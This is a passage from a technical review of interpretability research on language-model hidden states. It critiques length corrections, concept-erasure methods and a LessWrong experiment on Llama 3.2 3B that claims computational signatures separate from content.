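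*D* ≈ *s*√*T* / (*sT*) = 1/√*T*

which is 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. An observer might conclude that the longer walk was less purposeful, although both followed the same rule.

Because each hidden state depends heavily on its own token, successive states may scatter around a slowly moving centre rather than follow a random walk. If the states were independent draws around a fixed point, the last would on average be as far from the first as from the one before it. Directness would then be about 1/*T*, or 0.01 after 100 steps and 0.0025 after 400. The right correction for length therefore depends on how the states move.

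### Difficulty after a correction for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, studied this problem in models as they wrote solutions. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. They paired each of six models trained to reason at length with an instruction-tuned baseline from the same family. QwQ-32B and another reasoning model shared a baseline, so there were only five baselines.

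To measure difficulty, they collected the results of 32 models and fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It sets the probability that model *j* solves problem *i* to σ(θⱼ − *b*ᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ the problem's difficulty. They then recorded the hidden state at every tenth token, in five layers, and fitted a regression for each model and layer:

*D*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁ log *N*ᵢ + εᵢ

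Here *D*ᵢ is the average directness on problem *i*, and *N*ᵢ is the average solution length in tokens. The residual εᵢ is the difference between the directness and the value the regression predicts from length. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between this residual and the difficulty *b*ᵢ.

Before the correction, harder problems came with less direct paths. For reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation was −0.73. After the correction it was +0.41, so the sign had reversed. The corrected medians were:

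| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe the reversal as common to all three domains, but in mathematics the corrected median for reasoning models is barely above zero and the baselines' median is still negative. In satisfiability, reasoning models and baselines hardly differ. Only the programming results suggest that training a model to reason changes how its path varies with difficulty. This pattern appeared in all five layers they sampled.

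The programming result also depends on how well the regression removes the effect of length. If directness were exactly 1/√*N*, solutions of 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens would have values of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. Fitting a straight line against log *N* would leave residuals of about +0.004, −0.008 and +0.004, so the longest solution would seem more direct than the middle one only because of its length.

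Gjølbye and colleagues therefore tried three alternatives: a regression on 1/√*N*, a regression of log *D* on log *N*, and comparisons among solutions of similar length. The corrected correlations from the first alternative agreed closely with the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The rank correlation was −0.003 for the log-log regression and −0.62 for the comparisons at similar length.

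This disagreement is a serious weakness, because a log-log regression removes any power law, including 1/√*T* and 1/*T*. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning models and baselines on programming problems remained under all four corrections, though its size varied. This supports the existence of a gap, but its size and the ranking of individual models are much less certain.

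They also measured how unevenly a path bends, using the standard deviation of its Menger curvature. After correcting for length, the reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder programming problems, with a median correlation of −0.52, while the baselines' median was close to zero. Rankings by this measure were more consistent across the corrections, but the reasoning models' median still ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 depending on the correction, and the main correction left a moderate association with length.

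The corrected correlations are noisy as well. In one experiment, the researchers steered a reasoning model by adding vectors of different sizes to its hidden states. Three sets of runs used a vector of size zero, so they should have differed only by chance. Their corrected correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32.

### A different path or a different text

A gap between reasoning models and baselines could come from the texts they write. For most reasoning models, the measured text was a marked block of thinking. For baselines, it was everything before the first sign of an answer, which in programming was usually the start of a code block. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the cut on programming problems typically came 38% of the way through the output, compared with 97% in QwQ-32B. Gjølbye and colleagues found that moving the boundary made little difference to reasoning models but changed the correlations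 of baselines by 0.09 on average and by up to 0.22.

They also had three language models label each sentence of the programming solutions by what it did, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. In the four models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt statistically accounted for much of the link between difficulty and corrected directness. In the smallest of these models, the estimates were 82% and 98%, though these are not literal shares, since the estimates for some models exceed 100%. Changes of strategy and expressions of doubt are visible in the text, so the path may partly reflect what the model wrote.

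For programming problems, the correlation with difficulty was already present in the first tenth of the solution and then stayed about the same. This could mean that the model adopts a different procedure early on, or that hard problems lead to different opening sentences.

Fixed-text replay could help separate these possibilities. One could feed QwQ-32B's solutions through its baseline, which has a similar architecture, and compute the same correlation from the baseline's hidden states. If the baseline's path also became more direct on harder problems, the text alone could explain the result. If it did not, the difference would have to come from how the two models process the same words.

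Gjølbye and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model instead. They found directions in the hidden states from which a linear probe could predict the problem's difficulty, and removed them. On programming problems, this changed the corrected correlation only from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This is a weak test, because removing a few directions from a space of 3,584 dimensions is unlikely to change the distances between states much. In a better test, they steered the model along the main difficulty direction as it wrote, but this affected the correlation no more than steering along a random direction. The cause therefore remains unknown. These experiments also did not test whether changing the shape of the path would change the answer.

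### Movement across tokens and layers

Another way to limit the effect of length is to average the movement instead of measuring the whole path. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, combined movement between tokens with movement between layers. If *h*ₜˡ is the hidden state of token *t* after layer *l*, the two distances are

*a*ₜˡ = ‖*h*ₜˡ − *h*ₜ₋₁ˡ‖ and *b*ₜˡ = ‖*h*ₜˡ − *h*ₜˡ⁻¹‖

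For each token, softmax turns the distances between layers, *b*ₜˡ, into weights, so a layer that changes the token's hidden state more gets a larger weight. The score, called StALT, is the weighted sum of the distances between tokens, *a*ₜˡ, averaged over the text.

In practice, the weighting seems to select a single layer. For Qwen3-1.7B on the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, StALT predicted correct answers equally well, to four decimal places, at every softmax temperature from almost 0 to 10. The score is then roughly how far the hidden state moves between neighbouring tokens in the layer that changes the current token most.

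Furuya and Tanimura tested whether StALT was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, StALT's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.84 in three Qwen3 models. It was lower in other reasoning models, and often close to 0.5 in models without reasoning training.

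The score is not corrected for length by regression, but averaging over tokens keeps it from growing simply because a text is longer. It can still vary with length indirectly, because short and long solutions contain different kinds of sentences. Token count alone, with shorter answers predicted to be correct, was a strong baseline. Across 25 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, token count had the higher AUROC in 12 and StALT in 9, all with Qwen3 models. The other 4 were ties.

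Furuya and Tanimura found that StALT predicted correctness among answers of similar length, but they show this only for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. This makes it less likely that StALT merely measures length, at least in that model. The check does not cover the other models or the content of the answers.

They also argue that the size of the movement matters more than its direction, because replacing distance with cosine similarity gave AUROC values far below 0.5 in the Qwen3 models. But cosine similarity falls as the states' directions diverge, so its values should be reversed before the comparison. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this changes the AUROC from 0.17 to 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 for StALT. Direction may therefore be as informative as size.

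In further experiments, Furuya and Tanimura tried to change how much Qwen3-4B had to reason. On mathematics problems, StALT rose when they turned on the model's thinking mode. When they put part or all of a worked solution in the prompt, StALT fell for both correct and wrong answers. Each change also altered the text the model wrote and its length. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, turning on thinking mode lowered StALT even though accuracy rose. They suggest that the longer answers contained more recall, which diluted the average. That may be correct, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and testing it would require a separate measure of recall.

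### Reasoning energy

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Does It Think?*, measured change across layers within each numbered step of a written solution. Let *H*ₗ contain the hidden states of the step's tokens after layer *l*, with their average subtracted. The matrix *G*ₗ = *H*ₗ*H*ₗᵀ then records how similar each pair of tokens is. The change from one layer to the next is

*d*ₗ = 1 − tr(*G*ₗ*G*ₗ₊₁) / (‖*G*ₗ‖ ‖*G*ₗ₊₁‖)

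which is 0 if the pattern of similarities stays the same. Adding up *d*ₗ over the layers gives the step's *reasoning energy*. The name is a metaphor, because a transformer applies the same layers to every token, whether the step is easy or hard.

Wei and colleagues do not correct energy for the length of a step, so differences in energy between types of step could come partly from their lengths. If a step has only two tokens, subtracting their average leaves two equal and opposite vectors. The matrix *G*ₗ is then always a multiple of the same matrix, so the energy is zero whatever the layers do. In longer steps, the similarities can change in more ways.

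Wei and colleagues applied the measure to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on six datasets, and grouped the steps into seven types. The results varied between models. The final type often had the highest energy in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, but the lowest in Phi-4-mini. Wrong answers tended to have lower energy in some types of step, particularly near the end. They present this link as a correlation.

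They then trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the energies and the sequence of step types. For the main results, they also gave it the answer's total token count, but this does not remove the influence of length on the energies. In most cases, the classifier's F1 score matched or beat those of measures of the model's confidence. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged).

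But F1 can be high for a classifier that has learned nothing. If a share *p* of the answers is wrong, a rule that calls every answer wrong gets an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Phi-4-mini got 95% of the questions in one dataset wrong, so this rule scores 0.974 there, the same as the energy classifier. The classifier beat the rule by more than 0.02 in only one of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. That was Gemma-3-4B on mathematics problems, where the classifier scored 0.746 and the rule scored 0.675.

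The results are more favourable to the classifier on another of their measures, the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on choosing a threshold. The classifier did better than token count alone in 14 of the 18 combinations. For Phi-4-mini on GSM8K, for example, it scored 0.644 against 0.395. Some improvement is unsurprising, since token count was one of its inputs. Wei and colleagues also tested a version without token count, but they give only F1 scores for it. A stricter comparison would train one classifier on the lengths of the answer and each step, and another on the same lengths plus the energies.

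## Removing content from the measurement

After taking a measurement, an experimenter can try to remove the influence of content from the hidden states or from a number computed from them. The methods differ in what they guarantee, but each removes only the content that the experimenter has labelled or measured.

### Subtracting averages

Suppose a model writes about several topics in several modes, and *h*ᵢⱼ is the average hidden state of the text on topic *i* in mode *j*. Two-way analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits each state into four parts:

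*h*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the grand mean of all the states. The topic effect *a*ᵢ is the topic's average minus μ, the mode effect *b*ⱼ is the mode's average minus μ, and the interaction *c*ᵢⱼ is whatever remains. To remove the topic, the experimenter subtracts *a*ᵢ from every state.

Take two topics, A and B, two modes, linear (a plain explanation in order) and Socratic (an explanation through questions), and hidden states with only two coordinates:

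| | Linear | Socratic | Topic average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Topic B | (5, 0) | (5, 3) | (5, 1.5) |
| Mode average | (3, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) |

The topic averages differ by (4, 1) and the mode averages by (0, 2). The cosine between these directions is 1/√17, or about 0.24, so they are 76 degrees apart. Although the directions look fairly well separated, the mode effect depends on the topic. Changing from linear to Socratic adds (0, 1) in topic A and (0, 3) in topic B, which is three times as large. The average difference of (0, 2) is therefore wrong for both topics, and the interaction between topic and mode accounts for the error.

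If every topic appears equally often in every mode, subtracting the topic effects gives all topics the same average. The squared distances from the grand mean, which total 22, also split exactly into 17 for topic, 4 for mode and 1 for their interaction. The split is exact because the design is balanced, whether or not the topic and mode directions are at right angles.

The subtraction turns topic A's states into (3, 0.5) and (3, 1.5), and topic B's into (3, −0.5) and (3, 2.5). Both topics now average (3, 1), but the second coordinate is 0.5 away from 1 in topic A and 1.5 away in topic B, so that distance still identifies the topic. The method also needs a topic's average over all modes, which an observer with a single text on a new topic does not have. And it removes only what the texts on a topic share, so if Socratic texts contain more question marks, that difference remains in the mode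 effect.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) provides the clearest early case of nearly orthogonal parts. It applies the same decomposition to a token's position and its context, meaning the sequence it belongs to. In GPT-2, the averages for successive positions formed a smooth spiral in about 12 dimensions, while the averages for contexts clustered by document and topic. The cosine between position and context vectors was only about 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2 and BERT. A similar position structure appeared in BLOOM, another language model, even when the input was random tokens, which is good evidence that the structure does not depend on meaning.

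Separating the parts also helped explain what attention heads do. A head's score for a pair of tokens is a sum of terms, each combining the position or non-position part of one token with either part of the other. In GPT-2, the position terms mostly explained attention to neighbouring tokens, and the non-position terms explained attention to earlier copies of the current token.

The near-orthogonality is much weaker in other models. The cosine was about 0.15 in BLOOM and between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, compared with the 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random directions. They also note that the residual vectors, which they did not study closely, are not negligible and contain information about specific tokens. Even if position could be separated cleanly from content, it would still describe the text's form rather than how the model processes it.

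### Regressing on features of the text

With a single number such as entropy or directness, the experimenter can instead estimate how much of it the text explains. Let *z* be the measure and *x* a list of text features, such as length, counts of punctuation marks or a text embedding. The experimenter fits

*z* = α + β · *x* + *e*

and keeps the residual *e*. The corrections for length in the path studies worked this way.

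Least squares ensures that *e* has zero correlation with every listed feature over the texts used for fitting, but *e* can still depend on those features. Suppose a feature *x* takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and *z* = *x*². The best-fitting line is flat at 2/3, so the residuals are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, which still reveal whether *x* is zero. A more flexible regression could remove this dependence, but it would need more data. With 100 texts and an embedding of 768 numbers, even a linear regression can usually fit any measure perfectly, leaving residuals of zero. The experimenter should therefore fit the regression on some topics and compute the residuals on others.

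Regression can also remove too much. Suppose every Socratic text contains ten question marks, every linear text contains none, and *z* is higher for Socratic texts. Regressing *z* on the number of question marks removes the whole difference in *z* between the modes, whether *z* merely detects question marks or reflects a procedure that leads the model to ask questions. No statistical correction can distinguish these two cases when the feature and the mode always occur together. Replaying the same text under different instructions at least holds the question marks fixed.

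A common shortcut is to regress *z* on the text features and then compare the residuals with the original mode labels. This understates the signal even when the mode and the text features overlap only partially. If the features account for 75% of the variance in the labels, a true mode effect of 1 will appear as 0.25. An experimenter can avoid this by also regressing the mode labels on the features and comparing the two sets of residuals. Putting the mode and the features into one regression gives the same estimate.

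### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Linear erasure edits the hidden states so that linear probes can no longer use them to predict a labelled property, such as the topic. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) does this in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the topic.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier's weights read, by projecting the states onto the space at right angles to them.
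3. Train a new classifier on the projected states, and repeat until it does no better than chance.

The guarantee depends on the last classifier failing because the information is gone, but it may fail because it was poorly trained or had too few examples. Every round also removes dimensions that may hold other information. In the two-topic example, the classifier with the widest margin between the topics uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves topic A's states at 0 and 1 and topic B's at 0 and 3. A threshold at 2 still classifies three of the four states correctly, so another round removes the second coordinate, and with it both the topic and the mode. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so the loss is usually less severe.

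*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) needs only one step. For two topics, label one 0 and the other 1. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the states, and *s* the vector of covariances between each coordinate and the label. The edited state is

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *s* · [*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ)] / [*s*ᵀΣ⁻¹*s*]

The fraction measures how far the state leans towards one topic, and the formula subtracts the matching amount of *s*. With more topics, *s* becomes a matrix. In the example, LEACE gives exactly the same four states as subtracting the topic effects. Unlike that method, LEACE can edit a new text's state without knowing the topic, although it needs labelled texts to estimate *s*.

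After LEACE, the states have zero covariance with the labels, which means that every topic has the same average state. No linear predictor (a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant) then has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Among edits of the form *Ph* + *b* that achieve this, LEACE changes the states least in average squared distance.

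The proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss within a topic is at least the loss at that topic's average prediction. Since all topics have the same average state, a linear predictor has the same average prediction for all of them. Always predicting that value would therefore do at least as well as predicting from the states.

This guarantee holds exactly only for the distribution used to compute the averages and covariances. On new texts it holds approximately, and perhaps poorly if the experimenter estimated those quantities from few texts. It also applies to convex losses such as the log loss, but not to accuracy. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −1, −1 and 2 for one topic, and 1, 1 and −2 for another. Both topics average zero, so the guarantee is met, but guessing the topic from the coordinate's sign is right two-thirds of the time.

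A non-linear classifier can do even better, because distributions with equal averages can differ in other ways. In the two-topic example, the distance of the second coordinate from 1 still identifies the topic perfectly after LEACE. A small neural network can compute that distance, and a later feed-forward layer of the same transformer may be able to as well. Erasing a topic from one layer therefore does not ensure that later layers cannot recover it.

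LEACE fixes the problem with deleting perpendicular axes. In the earlier example with a topic score *t* and a mode score *m* = 0.8*t* + 0.6*n*, deleting the topic axis left *m* able to predict the topic. LEACE subtracts *t* from the first axis and 0.8*t* from the second, so only 0.6*n* remains, which is independent of the topic score. But this also removes 64% of the variance in the mode score. If the model uses different procedures for different topics, LEACE will delete part of the signal the experimenter is looking for.

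### Training a projection to ignore the topic

An experimenter can also train a projection *g* to keep the mode and discard the topic. *Contrastive* training compares a state *h* with a positive example *h*⁺, from the same mode but another topic, and with negative examples *h*⁻ from other modes. A typical loss is

*L* = −log [ *e*^(sim(*g*(*h*), *g*(*h*⁺))/τ) / Σ *e*^(sim(*g*(*h*), *g*(*h*′))/τ) ]

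where sim is the cosine similarity, τ sets the scale, and *h*′ ranges over the positive and negative examples. Reducing the loss moves texts in the same mode closer together. Negatives on the same topic as *h* are especially useful, because a projection that retained the topic would place them close to *h* and incur a high loss.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the topic is gone, and it can overfit as easily as a probe. A linear projection from the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B to 64 dimensions has 196,608 weights, while an experiment with 20 topics and five modes may have only 100 texts. Some projection could then produce five perfect clusters even with shuffled mode labels. The 950 possible pairs of texts in the same mode add no new data, since they all come from those 100 texts.

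Well-separated training clusters are very weak evidence, which matters for the LessWrong post because it uses a contrastive projection. The experimenter should test the projection on unseen topics and repeat the whole procedure with the mode labels shuffled within each topic. Even if the projection succeeds on new topics, the text's form could still explain the result.

### When a model might separate factors by itself

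These methods impose a separation on the hidden states from outside. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) studies when a transformer might learn such a separation during training. It supposes that several hidden factors generate the training data, each with a state that changes over time. To predict the next token well, a model has to track what the text so far implies about each factor's current state.

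A transformer could represent every combination of the factors' states jointly, which takes *d*₁ × … × *d*_N − 1 dimensions if factor *n* has a latent space of *d*ₙ dimensions. It could instead give each factor its own subspace, which takes only Σₙ(*d*ₙ − 1). For five factors with three dimensions each, the joint representation needs 242 dimensions and the factored one needs 10.

The factored version loses nothing if the factors are conditionally independent given the observed token. Formally, the operator that updates the latent state after token *x* must be a tensor product of one operator per factor:

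*T*⁽ˣ⁾ = *T*₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ *T*_N⁽ˣ⁾

Each token then updates the estimate for each factor separately, so estimates that start out independent stay independent. The factors may still influence one another through the tokens they produce.

Topic and style of explanation could easily violate this condition. In a plain explanation, the word "ball" suggests that the topic is sport. In an explanation by analogy, it may be part of a comparison and be only weak evidence of the topic. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on the style, and the estimates of topic and style become correlated.

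The theorem shows that orthogonal subspaces are sufficient under the condition, but not that training must produce them. Linearly independent subspaces at other angles could preserve the same information. Shai and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on small transformers with four layers and 120 dimensions. They generated sequences from five artificial factors and merged the five outputs at each step into a single token, so that nothing in the input marked the factors as separate.

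After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, compared with the 10 expected for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The dimensions of the five factors' subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned only 12, so they were nearly but not exactly orthogonal. The overlap between factors had fallen sharply only in each factor's first two principal directions.

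When the researchers replaced some tokens at random, which breaks the condition, the models still started with about 10 dimensions and added more only later in training. This suggests a bias towards representing factors separately, even when doing so somewhat reduces accuracy. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models share this bias, but their evidence comes from synthetic data. The factors in their theory are also causes of the text. A style of explanation could be one such factor, and a model could represent that style while reading somebody else's explanation, whatever procedure the model itself was using.

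Orthogonal components of a hidden state can still affect each other. Most current models normalise the hidden state before each attention layer by dividing it by its length. If a mode component and a perpendicular topic component each have length 1, the normalised mode component has length 1/√2, or 0.71. If the topic component grows to 3, the normalised mode component shrinks to 1/√10, or 0.32, although the mode has not changed. An experimenter who removes the topic component and then divides by the original length would reintroduce some information about the topic, because that length depends on the topic component.

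In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) prove that attention can read such components independently only if they are at right angles and each has a constant length. This condition favours models that learn orthogonal subspaces, but it is strict. Interference between components is hard to observe directly, so Menary and colleagues simulated it by changing the lengths of the vectors in models trained on addition. Changes of up to 10% made attention switch to a different token about 1% of the time.

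### A truth signal that depends on the type of step

Other evidence suggests that the signal is entangled with content. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on individual attention heads to predict, before a model had finished reasoning, whether it would reach the right answer. Accuracy levelled off near 55% at arbitrary tokens but exceeded 69% for several heads at the ends of sentences. When the researchers grouped the sentence-end states with k-means clustering and trained a separate probe for each group, accuracy rose to about 78%.

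Wang and colleagues conclude that the truth signal is entangled with the pattern of reasoning, such as making a plan or retrieving a fact. In the two-way decomposition, this is an interaction, because the difference between successful and unsuccessful reasoning varies with the type of step. Subtracting the average state for each type would not remove the interaction, since it leaves the difference within each type unchanged. If signals about processing behave the same way, looking for one direction that works everywhere is a mistake.

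It is less certain that the pattern of reasoning explains the result. The clustering algorithm receives only hidden states, so its groups could equally reflect the subject or difficulty of the problems. The use of several probes could also explain the result, since together they can fit more than a single probe can. Grouping the problems by subject would help test the first explanation, and using random groups of the same size would help rule out the second.

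### An index of 0.008

*Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision* (Kerce, 2026) describes a set of 163 features as capturing structure orthogonal to token identity. The features record how a small model's prediction develops from layer to layer, and how strongly and sharply its heads attend. Kerce clustered token predictions by these features, then clustered them again by their raw hidden states. The hidden-state clusters mostly followed word type, with punctuation in one cluster and verbs in another. The adjusted Rand index between the two clusterings was 0.008.

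This index measures how often two clusterings agree, across all pairs of items, on whether the two items belong together. It is corrected for chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical clusterings. A value of 0.008 therefore means that the two clusterings agree barely more than they would by chance. But Kerce compared the feature clusters with the raw clusters, not with the tokens, so the low value does not show that the feature clusters are unrelated to the tokens.

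Suppose nouns, verbs, conjunctions and pronouns are equally common. One clustering puts nouns with verbs and conjunctions with pronouns. Another puts nouns with conjunctions and verbs with pronouns. In a large sample, the adjusted Rand index between them is about 0, even though word type completely determines both. The index between each clustering and word type is 0.5.

Something like this may have happened here, because some of the feature clusters have a linguistic character. Kerce reports one cluster of conjunctions and relative pronouns, one of pronoun antecedents, and one of section headers. Comparing the feature clusters with word types and with the tokens themselves would test this directly. Training a classifier to predict the token from all 163 features would be a stricter test, because clustering discards most of the information in the features.

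### What a model can put into words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides hidden states differently, separating representations that are ready to influence what a model says from all the others. The method starts by measuring how a tiny change in a hidden state at layer *l* would affect the final hidden states of that token and later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix *J*ₗ. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix *W* gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving a hidden state along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

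The researchers define the *J-space* as the set of states formed by adding a few of these directions, usually at most 25 and with no negative weights. They split any state into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space is not a linear subspace, and because there are more tokens than dimensions, the directions together may span the whole residual stream. The remainder is therefore not a separate set of axes free of all verbalisable content.

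The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states, but it had a disproportionate influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. When the researchers swapped only the J-space part of the chosen item's representation for that of another item, the new item entered the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder of the representation. On questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the J-space part changed the answer accordingly in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6% of trials.

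Even if the J-space holds what a model can say, the rest of the model's state still carries a lot of content, so it can't be treated as processing alone. To represent a concept such as soccer, Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's state after a request to talk about it and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. About 93% of the variance in the result lay outside the J-space. The remainder also includes whatever the J-space method misses, and the researchers acknowledge that the method covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

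Conversely, the J-space contains descriptions of what the model is doing. While Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In another task, the model had to decide whether to repeat an earlier choice. The readings included the name of the strategy it was about to follow, and swapping the two strategies reversed its choice. The division between verbalisable and other representations is therefore not the same as the division between content and processing.

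Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a model can use the same information by different routes. Researchers gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and swapped the J-space representation of that language for that of another, such as French. The model then answered as if the passage were French when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the most active contents of the J-space left Claude fluent and able to find facts in a passage, but reduced its multi-step reasoning almost to zero.

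*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, finds the evidence for a working memory of this kind convincing and reports replicating the core claims in Qwen 3.6 27B. It describes the method as a way to find the variables a model stores, not the algorithm that computes them. The language experiment supports this, since the J-space readings alone could not show which route the model was using. "Spanish" appeared in them about equally often whether the model was naming the language or just continuing the passage. The researchers identified the route by changing the representation and seeing which answers changed.

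## Checking a claimed signal: the Llama 3.2 3B experiment

*Transformers Have Computational Signatures Orthogonal to Semantic Content*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, uses many of the methods described so far: instructed modes, crossed topics, summaries of internal states, a contrastive projection and a regression on the text. It concludes that Llama 3.2 3B carries a structured signal about how it processes a text, independent of what the text says. The experiment's classifier predicted the mode far better than chance, so it did detect something. The evidence that what it detected is independent of the text is much weaker, and one of the post's own results counts against that claim.

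### Three runs with different modes

The author gave the model a system prompt describing a way of reasoning, followed by a topic such as why the sky is blue. While the model wrote, a program recorded four groups of features:

- statistics of the logits, such as entropy and top-token probability
- attention patterns
- measures of how the KV cache changes as the text grows
- the residual stream, reduced to its directions of greatest variance by principal component analysis (PCA)

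A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicted the mode from these features. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 judged the finished texts without their labels. The last run added a classifier that saw only word counts, weighted by TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words found in many texts. Guessing among the five modes would score 20%.

| Run | Modes | Internal features | Judge | Word counts |
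|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | analytical, creative, uncertain, confident, emotional | 76% | 60% | not used |
| 2 | structured, associative, deliberative, compressed, pedagogical | 93% | 91% | not used |
| 3 | linear, analogical, Socratic, contrastive, dialectical | about 70% | no overall figure | 68% |

In the first run, the logits were the most informative group, scoring 57% on their own, compared with 48% for attention and 41% for the KV cache. The judge recognised every analytical and creative text but only 33% of the confident ones and 7% of the uncertain ones. The author concluded that the prompts had mostly changed the visible output.

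The second run used prompts for procedures instead of attitudes, and nearly all of the procedures could be identified from the texts. Deliberative texts were an exception, with the internal features scoring 87% and the judge 60%. On pedagogical texts, the features scored 80% and the judge 100%.

In the third run, the author therefore told the model to write flowing paragraphs in every mode. The internal features had their largest advantage on Socratic texts, identifying about 65% of them, compared with 45% for word counts and 28% for the judge, which called 12 of 18 linear. The author suggests that the model was planning through questions while writing what looked like plain exposition. Word counts did better on contrastive texts, identifying 95% of them with the help of phrases such as "in contrast", while the internal features identified only 60%.

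The KV cache was now the important group. Leaving it out reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points, while leaving out the logits reduced it by 1. The author infers that the signal moves deeper into the model as surface differences disappear. But the third run changed the modes as well as the format. An instruction to sound uncertain probably affects the entropy of the predictions more than an instruction to reason by analogy does, whatever the layout. Isolating the effect of the format would require running the same five modes with and without the paragraph rule.

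### Temperature and projections

In a separate test, the author varied only the sampling temperature, using 0.3 and 0.9. Logit features distinguished the two settings with 90% accuracy, while KV cache features performed at chance. In distinguishing the modes of the third run, KV cache features were 64% accurate and logit features were near chance. The author concludes from this reversal that the feature groups are functionally independent systems.

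The reversal shows that the two groups respond to different changes. It doesn't show that they are independent, because the model computes its logits from hidden states that draw on the KV cache. Even two summaries of the same numbers can respond to different changes. Replacing the list 4, 5, 6 with 5, 6, 7 changes only its average, while replacing it with 3, 5, 7 changes only its spread.

The author also asked whether the random forest was merely exploiting noise, and tried to find a projection in which the modes form clusters. The measure was the silhouette score. If *a* is a text's average distance to texts in its own mode and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other mode, the score is

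(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

which is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and 0 where clusters overlap. Linear projections gave a negative average. A small neural network raised it to 0.18, and classifying texts by their nearest neighbours in the projected space gave 63% accuracy. When the author kept only the 366 attention and KV cache features, about a fifth of the total, accuracy rose to 73%.

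The failure of the linear projections doesn't establish the post's interpretation that the signal lies on a curved manifold, since every linear reader also fails on four isolated points arranged as in the XOR example.

In the last test, the author trained the same kind of contrastive projection on internal features, text embeddings and word counts, and tested each on unseen topics. Internal features scored 78%, text embeddings 48% and word counts 14%. A regression from the text also failed to predict the internal features. The author concludes from these results that the internal features and the text measure entirely different things.

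### The commenter's objection and the author's reply

The commenter who objected that the experiment might only be classifying prompts also said that the post gave too little detail to interpret a figure such as 76%.

The test on unseen topics rules out clues tied to one topic but not differences of form, so the claim also depends on two arguments in the author's reply. The first is that the classifier does not respond to a system prompt when the user's message overrides it, so it is not simply detecting the prompt. The second is that several text-based methods do worse than the internal features, so the classifier is not simply detecting the style of the output.

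### What the prompt swap rules out

To test whether the classifier was detecting the system prompt, the experiment kept the Socratic prompt and added a user message telling the model to write linearly. The model complied. Using the features to distinguish the resulting texts from ordinary linear ones gave 50% accuracy, which is chance for two classes.

This is the experiment's best control. If the forest had been detecting the words of the system prompt, or its length, it should have told the two kinds of text apart. But the override changed several things at once:

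| What the classifier might detect | Its value in the swapped runs | Expected classification |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt | Socratic | Socratic |
| The user's instruction | linear | linear |
| The style of the output | linear | linear |
| The procedure | linear | linear |

The result rules out only the first row. The user's instruction is also in the KV cache and is closer to the text than the system prompt is. The output reads like linear exposition because the user asked for that style.

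A result at chance can also come from a small sample. The post does not give the number of swapped texts. If there were 20 of each kind and the classifier got 20 of the 40 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 35% to 65%, so it could still have a modest ability to tell the two kinds apart.

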